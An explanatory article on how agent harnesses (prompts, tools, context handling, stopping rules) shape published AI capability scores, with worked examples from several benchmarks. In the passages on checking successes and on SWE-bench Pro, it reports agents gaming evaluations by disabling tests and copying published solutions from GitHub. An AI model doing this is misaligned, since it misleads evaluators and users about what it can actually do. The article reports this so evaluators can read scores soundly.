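# Comparing AI capability claims made with different evaluation harnesses

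## What a reported capability score measures

A capability score is a published figure for how well an AI model performs some kind of task, such as the share of software bugs it fixed or exam questions it answered correctly. Developers publish scores when they release a model, independent testers publish their own, and buyers, researchers and governments compare the results. Testing a language model on exam questions requires little more than the questions, a prompt and an answer key. But many of the scores that now attract attention come from tasks in which the model has to read files, run programs and recover from its own mistakes over many steps.

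A language model cannot do those jobs alone, because it only takes in text (and often images) and puts out text. Other software has to give it the task, run the commands it writes and return the results. This software is called the harness. It builds the model's prompts, gives it tools, manages its context (the text the model has as input at any moment) and decides when to retry or stop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent built on a language model as the model and its harness together. An agent's score therefore measures both, even where the headline names only the model.

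### One coding task, step by step

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example in which an agent has to fix a program's login code, which lets people in when the password field is empty.

Before the model produces any output, the harness assembles a prompt from the fault report, general instructions and a description of each available tool. The harness's developers choose all of this. Their instructions may tell the model to write a test before it edits anything. The prompt may list the project's files or leave the model to find them. The tools may be only a command line, or they may include a search function designed for large codebases.

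The model then proposes an action, such as a request to open the file that handles logins. The proposal depends partly on the sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each word, and the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model writes out for itself before it acts. The proposal is still only text. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) strictly separates proposed actions from executed ones, because the harness has to interpret the text, check it against its permissions and pass it to a tool, and one proposal can lead to several executed actions or to none. If the model leaves out a bracket, for example, one harness might return an error message and let the model try again, another might repair the bracket without reporting the error, and a third might end the run.

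A tool executes the command in the environment, here an isolated copy of the project, with whatever time limit and internet access the tester allows. Suppose the model has edited the login file and now runs the project's tests, which print four thousand lines. That output would leave little room in the context for anything else, so the harness trims it. Keeping the first two hundred lines may cut the one line that names the failing test, while keeping the last two hundred may preserve it. The model's next step may therefore be completely different, even though the model and the edit are the same. On a long job, the record of earlier steps also grows too long, and many harnesses replace the older part with a summary.

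When the model signals that it has finished, a simple harness submits the work at once. A more complex one runs the tests first and has the model continue working if any fail. If the model keeps repeating steps without making progress, the harness has to stop it at some point and submit whatever exists.

A scorer then marks the result. In Anthropic's sketch, two of the tests check that the program rejects an empty password and a missing one. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects, passes a solution only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already worked. Other rules give partial credit. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing harnesses, divides each task into weighted parts and sets the whole score to zero if the agent breaks a safety rule. In its worked example, an agent cleans a sales dataset but fails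 on the written report and receives 0.79, whereas an all-or-nothing scorer would have marked the same files as a failure.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, reduce the loop to three procedures, which in slightly simplified notation look like this:

```
context                  =  C(state)
action                   ~  model(context)
(observation, new state) ~  U(state, action, task)
repeat until Stop(state) = 1
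```

The harness includes C, which builds the context; U, which executes the action and updates the record; and Stop, which ends the run. The model appears only in the second line, and it can access the state only through what C passes to it. A function outside the harness turns the record of the whole run into a score between 0 and 1.

The word "harness" has several meanings. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces one of them to software testing, where a test harness is the equipment that runs and observes the code under test. SWE-bench uses the word in this sense for the program that executes its tasks. Anthropic separates this *evaluation* harness, which runs and grades the tests, from the *agent* harness, which lets the model act. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses a much broader definition that covers all code and configuration apart from the model, including the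 sampling settings. Many writers call the agent harness a "scaffold", and usage is loose enough that Hugging Face published *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) to clarify the terms. The agent sense is the useful one for comparing scores, provided that the environment and the criteria for success are treated as outside the harness, as Zhang and colleagues do. Otherwise, an easier test could not be distinguished from a better harness.

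### The parts of a score

The example contains everything that goes into a score, and a short formula can hold it:

S(M, H, B, T, R) = the average, over all tasks x in T, of E[R(x, run)]

Here *run* is the complete record of model M working on task x inside harness H until it stops or uses up budget B. R scores that record, and E averages over random variation between runs, since the same system can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A published figure estimates S from a limited number of attempts.

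M is a particular version of a model and, in practice, the way a company serves it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, has found that some providers cut off a model's answers earlier than they advertise. H is the harness. B covers any limits the tester sets on time, money, the number of steps, or tokens (word fragments). The token limit, or token budget, is the most text the model may read and write on one task. T is the set of tasks the tester actually ran, which may differ from the full set in the named benchmark. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble.

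R includes the rule for combining several attempts, which can change the score a lot. If an agent solves a given task three times in four, the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. Both are legitimate measures. The first matters to someone who can check each attempt and discard the bad ones, and the second matters to a company that lets an agent deal with customers unsupervised.

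The boundaries between these terms are partly conventional. When Wang and colleagues swap harnesses, they hold fixed the tasks, the model version, the serving software, the context window and the time limit, but they use each harness's own output limits and sampling settings, because these ship with the harness. Another tester could reasonably count those settings under M or B, but cannot leave them out, because every run has some value for each.

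A capability test produces a system score, which is the result of a model and its harness together under a stated budget and scoring rule. "Model M scores 72%" reports a system score without the harness, budget or scoring rule. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks such scores cannot support comparisons between models unless the harness is public. They also complain that readers interpret the same number in incompatible ways: as a fact about the model, as a sign of the field's progress and as a guide to deploying the agent. They consider only the last interpretation well defined. That seems right when the test conditions are not reported. A tester who reports them can answer more than the deployment question, though different questions require different conditions.

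### Three questions behind one number

To compare models under equal conditions, testers usually use a standard harness, which they apply unchanged to every model. Epoch AI considers this usually sufficient for comparing models, and warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test. However, a standard harness has its own tool formats and rules for trimming text, which may suit one model better than another, so the ranking strictly applies only under that harness.

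A company choosing a coding assistant instead wants to know what a given product can do. The product usually comes with a native harness, one built or tuned for a single developer's models, as Anthropic built Claude Code for Claude. Removing that harness to make the comparison fair would mean testing something the company isn't going to buy.

A score can also measure the most that a model could be made to do. This matters to anyone worried about misuse, since an attacker has no reason to keep the default settings. Measuring it requires elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, compute or further training to get the best performance a model is capable of. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asks for a score that reflects what plausible enhancement after training could unlock. Elicitation may involve a task-specific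 harness, which contains human knowledge about the particular tasks in the test. For the login fault, that could be a tool that scans authentication code for missing checks on empty values.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science spans nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to always mark every model's output by the same criteria, but allows prompts and settings to vary with the purpose of the test. It also notes that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

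The following figures are invented. Three models attempt the same 100 coding tasks under the same scoring rule.

| | Standard harness | Developer's own product | Best setup anyone has tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 58 | 61 | 70 |
| Model B | 52 | 72 | 74 |
| Model C | 45 | 50 | 83 |

All three columns are accurate, but each ranks a different model first. Model A scores highest under equal conditions. Model B scores highest as a product, perhaps because its developer trained it on the same tools the product includes. Model C comes last in both of those columns but has the highest ceiling. It may handle the standard harness's tool format poorly, and its developer may sell it with a tight token budget to keep the price down, so its strength would appear only when someone pays for long runs and better tools.

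Comparing scores across columns is misleading. If B's developer advertises 72 and A's score on an independent leaderboard is 58, B appears to lead by 14 points. But B trails A by 6 points in the standard harness (52 to 58), and its change of setup adds 20 points (52 to 72). Readers can't work this out from the two published scores alone.

Model C illustrates the elicitation gap, the difference between the capability a test elicited from a model and what a better setup could elicit. A tester who used only the standard harness would report 45 and miss at least 38 points, since 83 is only the best result so far. If a safety policy set its threshold at 80, only Model C would cross it, although it looked weakest in the ordinary tests. Epoch AI advises using leading products such as Claude Code to assess frontier capability, which nearly equates a model's score in a product with its ceiling. The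 two may be close in many cases, but in the table the best product score is 72 and the highest ceiling is 83.

### Why success and failure carry different weight

A model can do a task if there is some setup in which it succeeds, so one genuine success in any harness, at any budget, is enough to show that it can. A failure shows only that the model didn't succeed in that setup, and there are always others that nobody has tried.

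Repeating a failed test mainly provides evidence about the setup that was tested. Twenty failures in a row are fairly strong evidence that this setup has a low success rate, since a system with a true success rate of 14% would fail all twenty times only about one time in twenty. The same calculation does not apply to the model with a different search tool or ten times the budget. Failures in many varied and serious attempts do make it less likely that a working setup is easy to find, but that conclusion rests on a judgement about the quality of the search and is never a proof.

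An agent may fail a task for reasons unrelated to its ability. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. When a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, Anthropic advises suspecting the task first. In another of its examples, Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the scorer marked the attempt as a failure.

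Successes need checking too. Agents sometimes find the answers online or disable the tests they are supposed to pass, and NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to read the records of runs for such cheating. A success can also be luck, since a blind guess on a four-option exam question is right a quarter of the time. Even a genuine success shows that the *system*, meaning the model and harness together, can do the task. If a task-specific harness gives the model the name of the faulty file and the sort of fault to look for, the system has repaired the login code, but whoever wrote the harness did part of the work. Readers cannot tell from the score alone how much of the credit belongs to the model.

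Elicitation can also inflate a score when an evaluator adjusts prompts on the same tasks that produce the final result, because this partly fits the prompts to those tasks. The International Network therefore recommends tuning on one portion of the tasks, typically 70 to 80%, and keeping the rest unseen for the reported result. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls elicitation part science and part craft, and says current methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

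This matters most for claims of safety. When a developer reports that its model cannot help with a serious cyberattack, the evidence consists largely of failed attempts, so its value depends on how hard the testers tried to make the model succeed. METR (2024) suggests adding a safety margin to such results, because the developer may improve the setup before the next round of tests, or someone may steal the model and improve it. The size of the margin should depend on how much a better setup can raise a score.

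## How far a change of harness moves the score

The direct way to measure the effect of a harness is to run the same model on the same tasks with different harnesses and compare the scores. Most such experiments report differences of between about 1 and 28 percentage points. That spread comes partly from the harnesses and partly from the choice of tasks, the treatment of crashed runs and chance.

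Changing the harness has little effect on exam-question scores. Epoch AI tested the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeats with unchanged software varied by about as much. Scores on agent tasks are more sensitive to the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changes the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, and it considers the harness the largest single influence on the result. It doesn't name the harnesses or give a margin of error, so these maximum figures indicate the size of the effect but don't help explain it.

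### Experiments that found large differences

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues also report their own test on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They built three harnesses. The minimal one gave the model long-winded tool descriptions, never shortened the context and did not retry anything. The improved one compressed the context, simplified the tools and retried failed calls. The full one added a self-check after every step, a detector for repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state. Each model made two runs in each harness, with at most 50 steps per task. The scores are percentages of tasks solved:

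| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The full harness raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5 points each, while models in the same harness never differed by more than 5 points. GLM-5.1 came second in the minimal harness, last in the improved one and first in the full one.

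The design favours this outcome. The experimenters picked models with nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard, which keeps the differences between models small, and deliberately started from a harness that lacked basic features. The changes in ranking are also fragile, because eight of the nine gaps between models are 3 points or less, or at most six attempts out of 200. The rise from the minimal to the full harness is firmer evidence, because all three models' scores went up.

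Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered the hypotheses and the analysis publicly before collecting any data. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and calculation. The experiment used 139 of them at two levels of difficulty, with five models and three attempts per question in each of three harnesses:

- ReAct is a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
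- Planner-actor-rater gives the model three roles. It plans, then acts, then rates its own answer, and it continues until the rater accepts.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a plan without any tools, then starts a fresh prompt that carries the plan out.

The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in planner-actor-rater. The 28-point difference has a 95% interval for sampling error of 21 to 36 points.

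This figure excludes attempts that ended because of a software fault. The fault occurred when the model tried to fetch a web page whose address the software had already cleared from its context, and Anthropic's API returned an error code that Anthropic's client library could not read. It affected 43 of Opus's 258 attempts in planner-actor-rater and none in ReAct. If these attempts count as failures, the gap shrinks to 14 points, with an interval of 7 to 22.

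Starace regards the larger figure as the corrected one, but it is probably too high. The fault occurred in runs long enough for the software to start clearing the context, and questions that need long runs are likely to be harder than average. Leaving them out on one side of the comparison inflates that side's score. It is also debatable whether the fault should count as an outside accident, since losing track of a web address is the kind of error a harness can make. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

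The harnesses also differed in their tools, as ReAct had a web browser while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Comparing the two harnesses with identical tools is therefore cleaner, and Opus scored almost the same on both, at 84% and 82%. The large gap was between ReAct and the other two, and it could have come from the loop, the tools, or both.

Two other models' scores did change substantially when the tools stayed the same. On the harder questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 51% in planner-actor-rater but only 25% in planner-then-executor. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in planner-then-executor, scoring 86% compared with 75% in planner-actor-rater. Both differences are well outside the margin of error. Haiku may have scored lower because a weak model writes a poor plan and then has no rater to send it back, though the data don't establish this.

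GPT-5.5's score differed by only 6 points between its best and worst harness, which could be chance, since the interval for the difference runs from −2 to 13. Even if several harnesses are equally good, chance will usually produce a gap between the best and worst scores, so a small gap is weak evidence that the harnesses differ.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, which matches Epoch AI's remark that harnesses matter most for weaker ones. Anthropic's three models fit the prediction on the easier questions, with the faulty runs removed. The gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for the mid-sized Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. A strong model may make up for a poor harness only when the task is easy for it. All five models ran with their extended reasoning switched off, which may have made a separate planning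 step more helpful.

Neither of these experiments used the harnesses that people buy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PolyWorkBench*, ran eight models in four existing agent programs: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes. The benchmark consists of 67 office tasks that mix languages, such as turning Japanese receipts into an English spreadsheet. Each task had a time limit of 30 minutes and a score from 0 to 1 with partial credit. Three of the eight models show the range of outcomes:

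| | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Hermes | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.923 | 0.778 | 0.805 | 0.698 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.815 | 0.794 | 0.837 | 0.808 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.781 |

Opus 4.8 leads all other models by a wide margin in Claude Code but is third from last in Codex, while GLM-5.1 scores almost the same in every harness tested. The effect of changing the harness therefore depends on the model, and a test of only one model may not show how much the harness affects others.

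Li and colleagues report the best of three runs in each cell, rather than the more usual average, and give no margins of error. When they take the best of the three runs separately for each task, the range for Opus 4.8 narrows from 0.225 to 0.141, so Opus managed some tasks in Codex on one run and failed them on another. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, the text puts the gain from extra runs for GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw at 0.131, but the results table implies 0.040. Such errors probably don't explain a gap as wide as that of Opus 4.8, but the order of entries with similar scores is unreliable.

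### An experiment that found small differences

SWE-bench Pro is a set of longer coding tasks than those in SWE-bench Verified. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found faults in many of the tasks, and they repaired or removed 480 of the 731. They then ran three open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, on the remaining 642 tasks in three harnesses. One of these, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode have separate tools for reading, searching and editing, and no such limit. The percentages solved were:

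| | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Chance could explain all the differences for GLM-5.3. For Kimi K3, only the 1.7-point difference between Pi and OpenCode is statistically detectable. Only Inkling showed a large difference, scoring 7.5 points higher in OpenCode than in Pi, with an interval of 4.7 to 10.2. It solved 66 tasks in OpenCode that it failed in Pi, and 18 in Pi that it failed in OpenCode.

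Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in individual results (solved or not solved) each factor explains. The task accounts for 32%, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest is unexplained variation, which includes luck.

A harness can explain only 0.3% of the variation between attempts and still make a difference that users would care about. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, depending mostly on the task and on luck, so even a useful improvement in the average score explains little of that variation. In this experiment, 0.3% corresponds to average scores of 94.3% in mini-swe-agent, 92.2% in Pi and 95.2% in OpenCode. The same calculation for the three harnesses that Zhang and colleagues built gives only about 0.7%, although their average scores rise from 53% to 63%. The size of the effect does differ between the two experiments, but by much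 less than their headline statistics suggest.

The high scores also limit what a harness can add, since a model that already solves 96% of the tasks can gain at most 4 points. Dan and colleagues separately counted results on the 51 hardest tasks. Inkling solved 21 of these in Pi, 29 in mini-swe-agent and 32 in OpenCode (41% to 63%). But GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every harness, so easy tasks alone don't explain its stability.

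The harness had a clearer effect on token use than on the score. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, for nearly the same score, but GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three harnesses.

### Which parts of a harness matter

The tools determine how much a model can do in one step. With a good search tool it can find the relevant function at once, but with only a command line it may have to print and read several files. More tools are not always better, because the model has to choose among them. Zhang and colleagues cite a report by the software company Vercel that its agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after it cut the number of tools from 15 to 2. They also cite a gain of about 2 points on SWE-bench Pro from adding a single search assistant. Both results come from other people's tests, and the agent that reached 100% was probably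 tested on a short list of tasks.

Context handling is a trade-off between running out of room and discarding something the model will need. In the GAIA experiment, 33 attempts ended because the input became too long, and 27 of them were by Haiku in planner-actor-rater, where three roles add to the same record. Opus had the opposite problem when it tried to fetch pages whose addresses were no longer in its context. Models with smaller context windows face this trade-off earlier.

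Harnesses can limit the time for individual commands and for the whole task. A command limit matters when a project's tests take several minutes to run. In mini-swe-agent, the 30-second limit would stop those tests, so the model has to start them in the background and check back later. With a limit on the whole task, the score also depends on how the harness treats unfinished runs. Dan and colleagues limited each run to about 50 minutes and graded whatever code existed when time ran out. In their main tests, 78 runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit, and 65 of them passed. If the harness had discarded unfinished runs, the model's score would have dropped by about 10 points.

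A harness can do so much of a task that the model barely affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original harness repeated failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Claude and Kimi each scored 97.5 out of 100 on the published leaderboard, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

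The researchers then gave these jobs to the models and checked the submitted records against the correct ones. On one task with duplicated records, seven models had scored a perfect 1.0 in the original harness. In the new harness, four still did, but GPT-4o fell to 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B fell to 0. Llama had retrieved about 83% of the records in an intermediate harness. It failed in the new one largely because it often submitted nothing usable when it had to write out and submit the data itself. The new score therefore reflects how well a model writes out and submits data, as well as how well it copes with errors.

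The stopping rule determines whether the work gets checked before submission. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, runs in which the model tested its code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success, after adjustment for harness, programming language and length of run. Testing may not have caused the success, since a model may be more likely to reach the testing stage when the task is going well. Letting the model continue is not enough by itself, as failed runs typically produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as successful ones.

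A rater can catch mistakes that a simple loop would submit. On the harder GAIA questions, planner-actor-rater reached a correct answer in 57% of attempts with at least one tool error, compared with 38% for ReAct. Planner-then-executor, which has no rater, reached 51%, so the rater cannot explain the whole gap between planner-actor-rater and ReAct.

### Why the experiments disagree

The harnesses differ in maturity. The minimal harness in the SWE-bench Verified experiment could not retry a failed call or shorten its context, so adding these features produced a large gain. Pi and OpenCode have the basic tools for coding work, and even the sparse mini-swe-agent lets a capable model build what it needs from the command line. A general harness can also do badly at specialised work. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard found that o4-mini scored nearly 48 points lower with a general-purpose harness than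 with one made for coding. The difference between two well-made coding harnesses should therefore be smaller than the difference between a product and a bare loop.

Maturity cannot explain the results for Opus 4.8, because Claude Code and Codex are both finished products. Familiarity is a plausible reason, since the model's training may have included the tools of Claude Code, its native harness. But GPT-5.5 scored higher in Hermes and in Claude Code than in Codex, its own developer's harness, and Opus 4.7 scored marginally higher in Hermes than in Claude Code. The advantage of a native harness seems to depend on the model, and none of these experiments tests familiarity directly. A direct test would change only the tools' names and formats, not their functions.

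The experiments also differed in their limits on context and steps. Dan and colleagues gave their models a context window of a million tokens and set no limit on steps, so the harness rarely had to discard anything. The models in the GAIA experiment had context windows of only 200,000 tokens, and the SWE-bench Verified experiment capped each run at 50 steps. Under tight limits, a harness that wastes space or steps makes the model fail tasks it could otherwise have finished. With generous limits, the same waste mostly raises the cost of a run, which fits the results for Kimi K3.

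Some of the reported effects may be due to chance. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also tested three models in the four harnesses that come with tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with simulated customers. Changing the harness moved the same model's score by up to 0.267. It also changed the ranking, with GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and last in another. But each model attempted only 15 tasks per harness, once each, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks.

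Solving 13 of the 15 tasks instead of 11 would raise the score from 0.733 to 0.867. If every task has an 80% chance of success, two runs of the same system will differ by at least two tasks about half the time, and by at least four tasks about one time in nine. The largest difference among many comparisons will look more impressive still. None of the researchers' statistical tests found a significant difference, and they put the noise at about the same size as the effect.

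Dan and colleagues ran the same 642 tasks in every harness, so they could detect a difference of 1.7 points. The GAIA experiment used 86 harder questions with three attempts at each, which leaves a margin of about 7 or 8 points either way on a typical comparison. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of chance on each question's result, but they do not make the set of questions larger or more varied.

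### The SWE-bench Pro figures for Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5 has at least three different scores on the original SWE-bench Pro: 45.9%, 49.75% and 55.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between the lowest and the highest to the harness. They report that the model scored 45.9% in SEAL, the benchmark's standard harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code. They took both numbers from a leaderboard page that the company Morph published in March 2026. They say that the two harnesses differ in execution, tools and context, but give no token budget or number of attempts for either score.

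The public version of the benchmark had 731 tasks. Solving 405 of them gives 55.4%, but no whole number of solved tasks gives 45.9% (335 rounds to 45.8% and 336 to 46.0%) or 49.75%. Unless someone rounded them unusually, these two scores must be averages over several runs or come from a slightly different set of tasks. For example, solving 335 out of 730 tasks gives 45.9%.

With several hundred tasks, chance alone is unlikely to explain the 9.5-point gap between the lowest and highest figures, but it could explain much of the gap between 45.9% and 49.75%. Without knowing the harness and budget behind the middle figure, a reader cannot tell whether it comes from a third setup or from another run of one of the first two.

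Copied answers may also help explain high scores on the original benchmark. While preparing the new version, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 it lost make up almost 16% of the benchmark, considerably more than the gap between SEAL and Claude Code. Dan and colleagues do not identify the model, and nothing indicates that Opus 4.5 did the same. But a model can copy solutions this way only if its harness gives it web access, so two harnesses could differ in access to the answers as well as in quality.

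The available figures are therefore not enough to determine how many of the 9.5 points Claude Code added. Results from the repaired benchmark don't help, because those published cover only newer models, and scores on its corrected tasks are not comparable with the old ones. Measuring Claude Code's contribution would require a new test of Opus 4.5 in both harnesses, on the same tasks, with the same limits and no access to GitHub.

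## Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 case is better documented than the Opus 4.5 figures. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that built the benchmark, ran one model on the same tasks in two harnesses and published both results with their costs. The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. The harnesses differed mainly in what the model kept from one move to the next.

### Games without instructions

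The benchmark consists of 135 small computer games. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses from at most seven actions, such as pressing a key, clicking on a cell or undoing the last move. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes one game in which the player has to work out that small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it.

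Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The score depends on the number of actions, so that a program can't do well by trying everything. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives this rule for a completed level, with a cap on the bonus for beating the human figure:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among first-time players who finished the level. If that figure is 10 and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25% for the level. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels carry more weight, so a model that finishes only the first of six levels scores at most 1/21 for that game, or about 5%. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions.

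Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the remaining 55 for a competition. Official scores come from the semi-private set, whose games harness builders cannot study in advance.

### What the model keeps between moves

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same short prompt and no tools. Most leading models write hidden reasoning before their visible reply, and the harness carries only the reply over to the next turn. The prompt tells the model that its entire reply will carry over, so the model can leave itself notes there, but it loses any reasoning it doesn't include. ARC Prize at first described this setup as having no harness.

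The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history holds at most 42 grids. One level of the game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so a model's first moves could be dropped from the history before it finished the level.

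The Provider Adapter harness instead uses the context features that each developer builds into its API. For OpenAI's models, it returns the hidden reasoning to the model with every request (retained reasoning) and summarises the older part of a long conversation (compaction).

Suppose a model clicks on a tile and four neighbouring tiles change. In its hidden reasoning, it works out that every click shifts the neighbours by one colour, but its reply contains only the next click and the words "try the top row". The model still has the rule on its next move with the Provider Adapter, but in the Standard harness it has to work out the rule again from the recorded grids.

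### The launch and the transfer test

Every leading model scored below 1% when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026. In the April version of the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejected the objection that the bare setup had caused the low scores. He argued that ordinary people solve the games without instructions or tools, so a generally intelligent system should not need special help either (The Decoder, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*).

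ARC Prize also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University let the model search its past moves with Python code. With this harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with and without it. ARC Prize concluded that success on games a harness's builders have seen does not carry over to unseen games.

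The two results support this conclusion less than they seem to. The Decoder calls TR87 a known game, but the paper names the three known games as ls20, ft09 and vc33. The harness may therefore have succeeded on one new game and failed on another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where anyone can submit results, lists an agent by the same Duke researchers with a self-reported 50.2% across all 25 public games. If this is the same harness, then even with perfect scores on the three known games, it would have averaged about 43% on the other 22, which would be substantial transfer.

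The result on TR87 shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and send valid moves through the API, so an inability to do either doesn't explain its score of 0% without the Duke harness.

### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% in the months that followed. ARC Prize studied the recorded runs in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI says this analysis prompted it to examine its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an official score of 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.16% on 24 July 2026, and OpenAI published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol five days later.

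On the 25 public games, OpenAI measured 13.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The model also produced only a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI's explanation is that in the official harness the model had to interpret the game afresh at every move, and then lost its record of early moves as well. For comparison, OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%. (ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve all the games means that at least two testers finished each one.)

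The score tripled from 13.3% to 38.3%. Comparing 38.3% with the official 7.8% would overstate the effect of the two settings, because the official score comes from the semi-private games. OpenAI ran the test itself. It published no score for either setting alone, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores come from different harnesses and games as well as different models. There is no agreed way to correct for the games, because ARC Prize's paper describes the public set as easier than the hidden sets, while its current testing policy describes it as harder than the semi-private one. In the official harness, Sol did better on the public games than on the hidden ones.

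ARC Prize first replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Chollet then ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general API settings that were not built for ARC-AGI-3 and that all customers could use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could create a parity problem, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

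The Decoder also asks whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older type of API, without features that Anthropic's API already offered. If so, the official harness treated the two companies' models less equally than its shared prompt suggests, and part of Opus 5's lead over Sol could come from the difference between the APIs.

### Astra in both harnesses

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games:

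| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

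The Provider Adapter gave a higher score for less money at every effort level. The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are each harness's best scores and come from different effort levels. The gap is 36 points when both harnesses run at max effort and 45 points when both run at high.

Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. This fits OpenAI's account, since a model that keeps its earlier conclusions has less to work out at each move. But ARC Prize bases each figure on a single run, so small differences mean little. Chance may partly explain why low effort scored worse than none.

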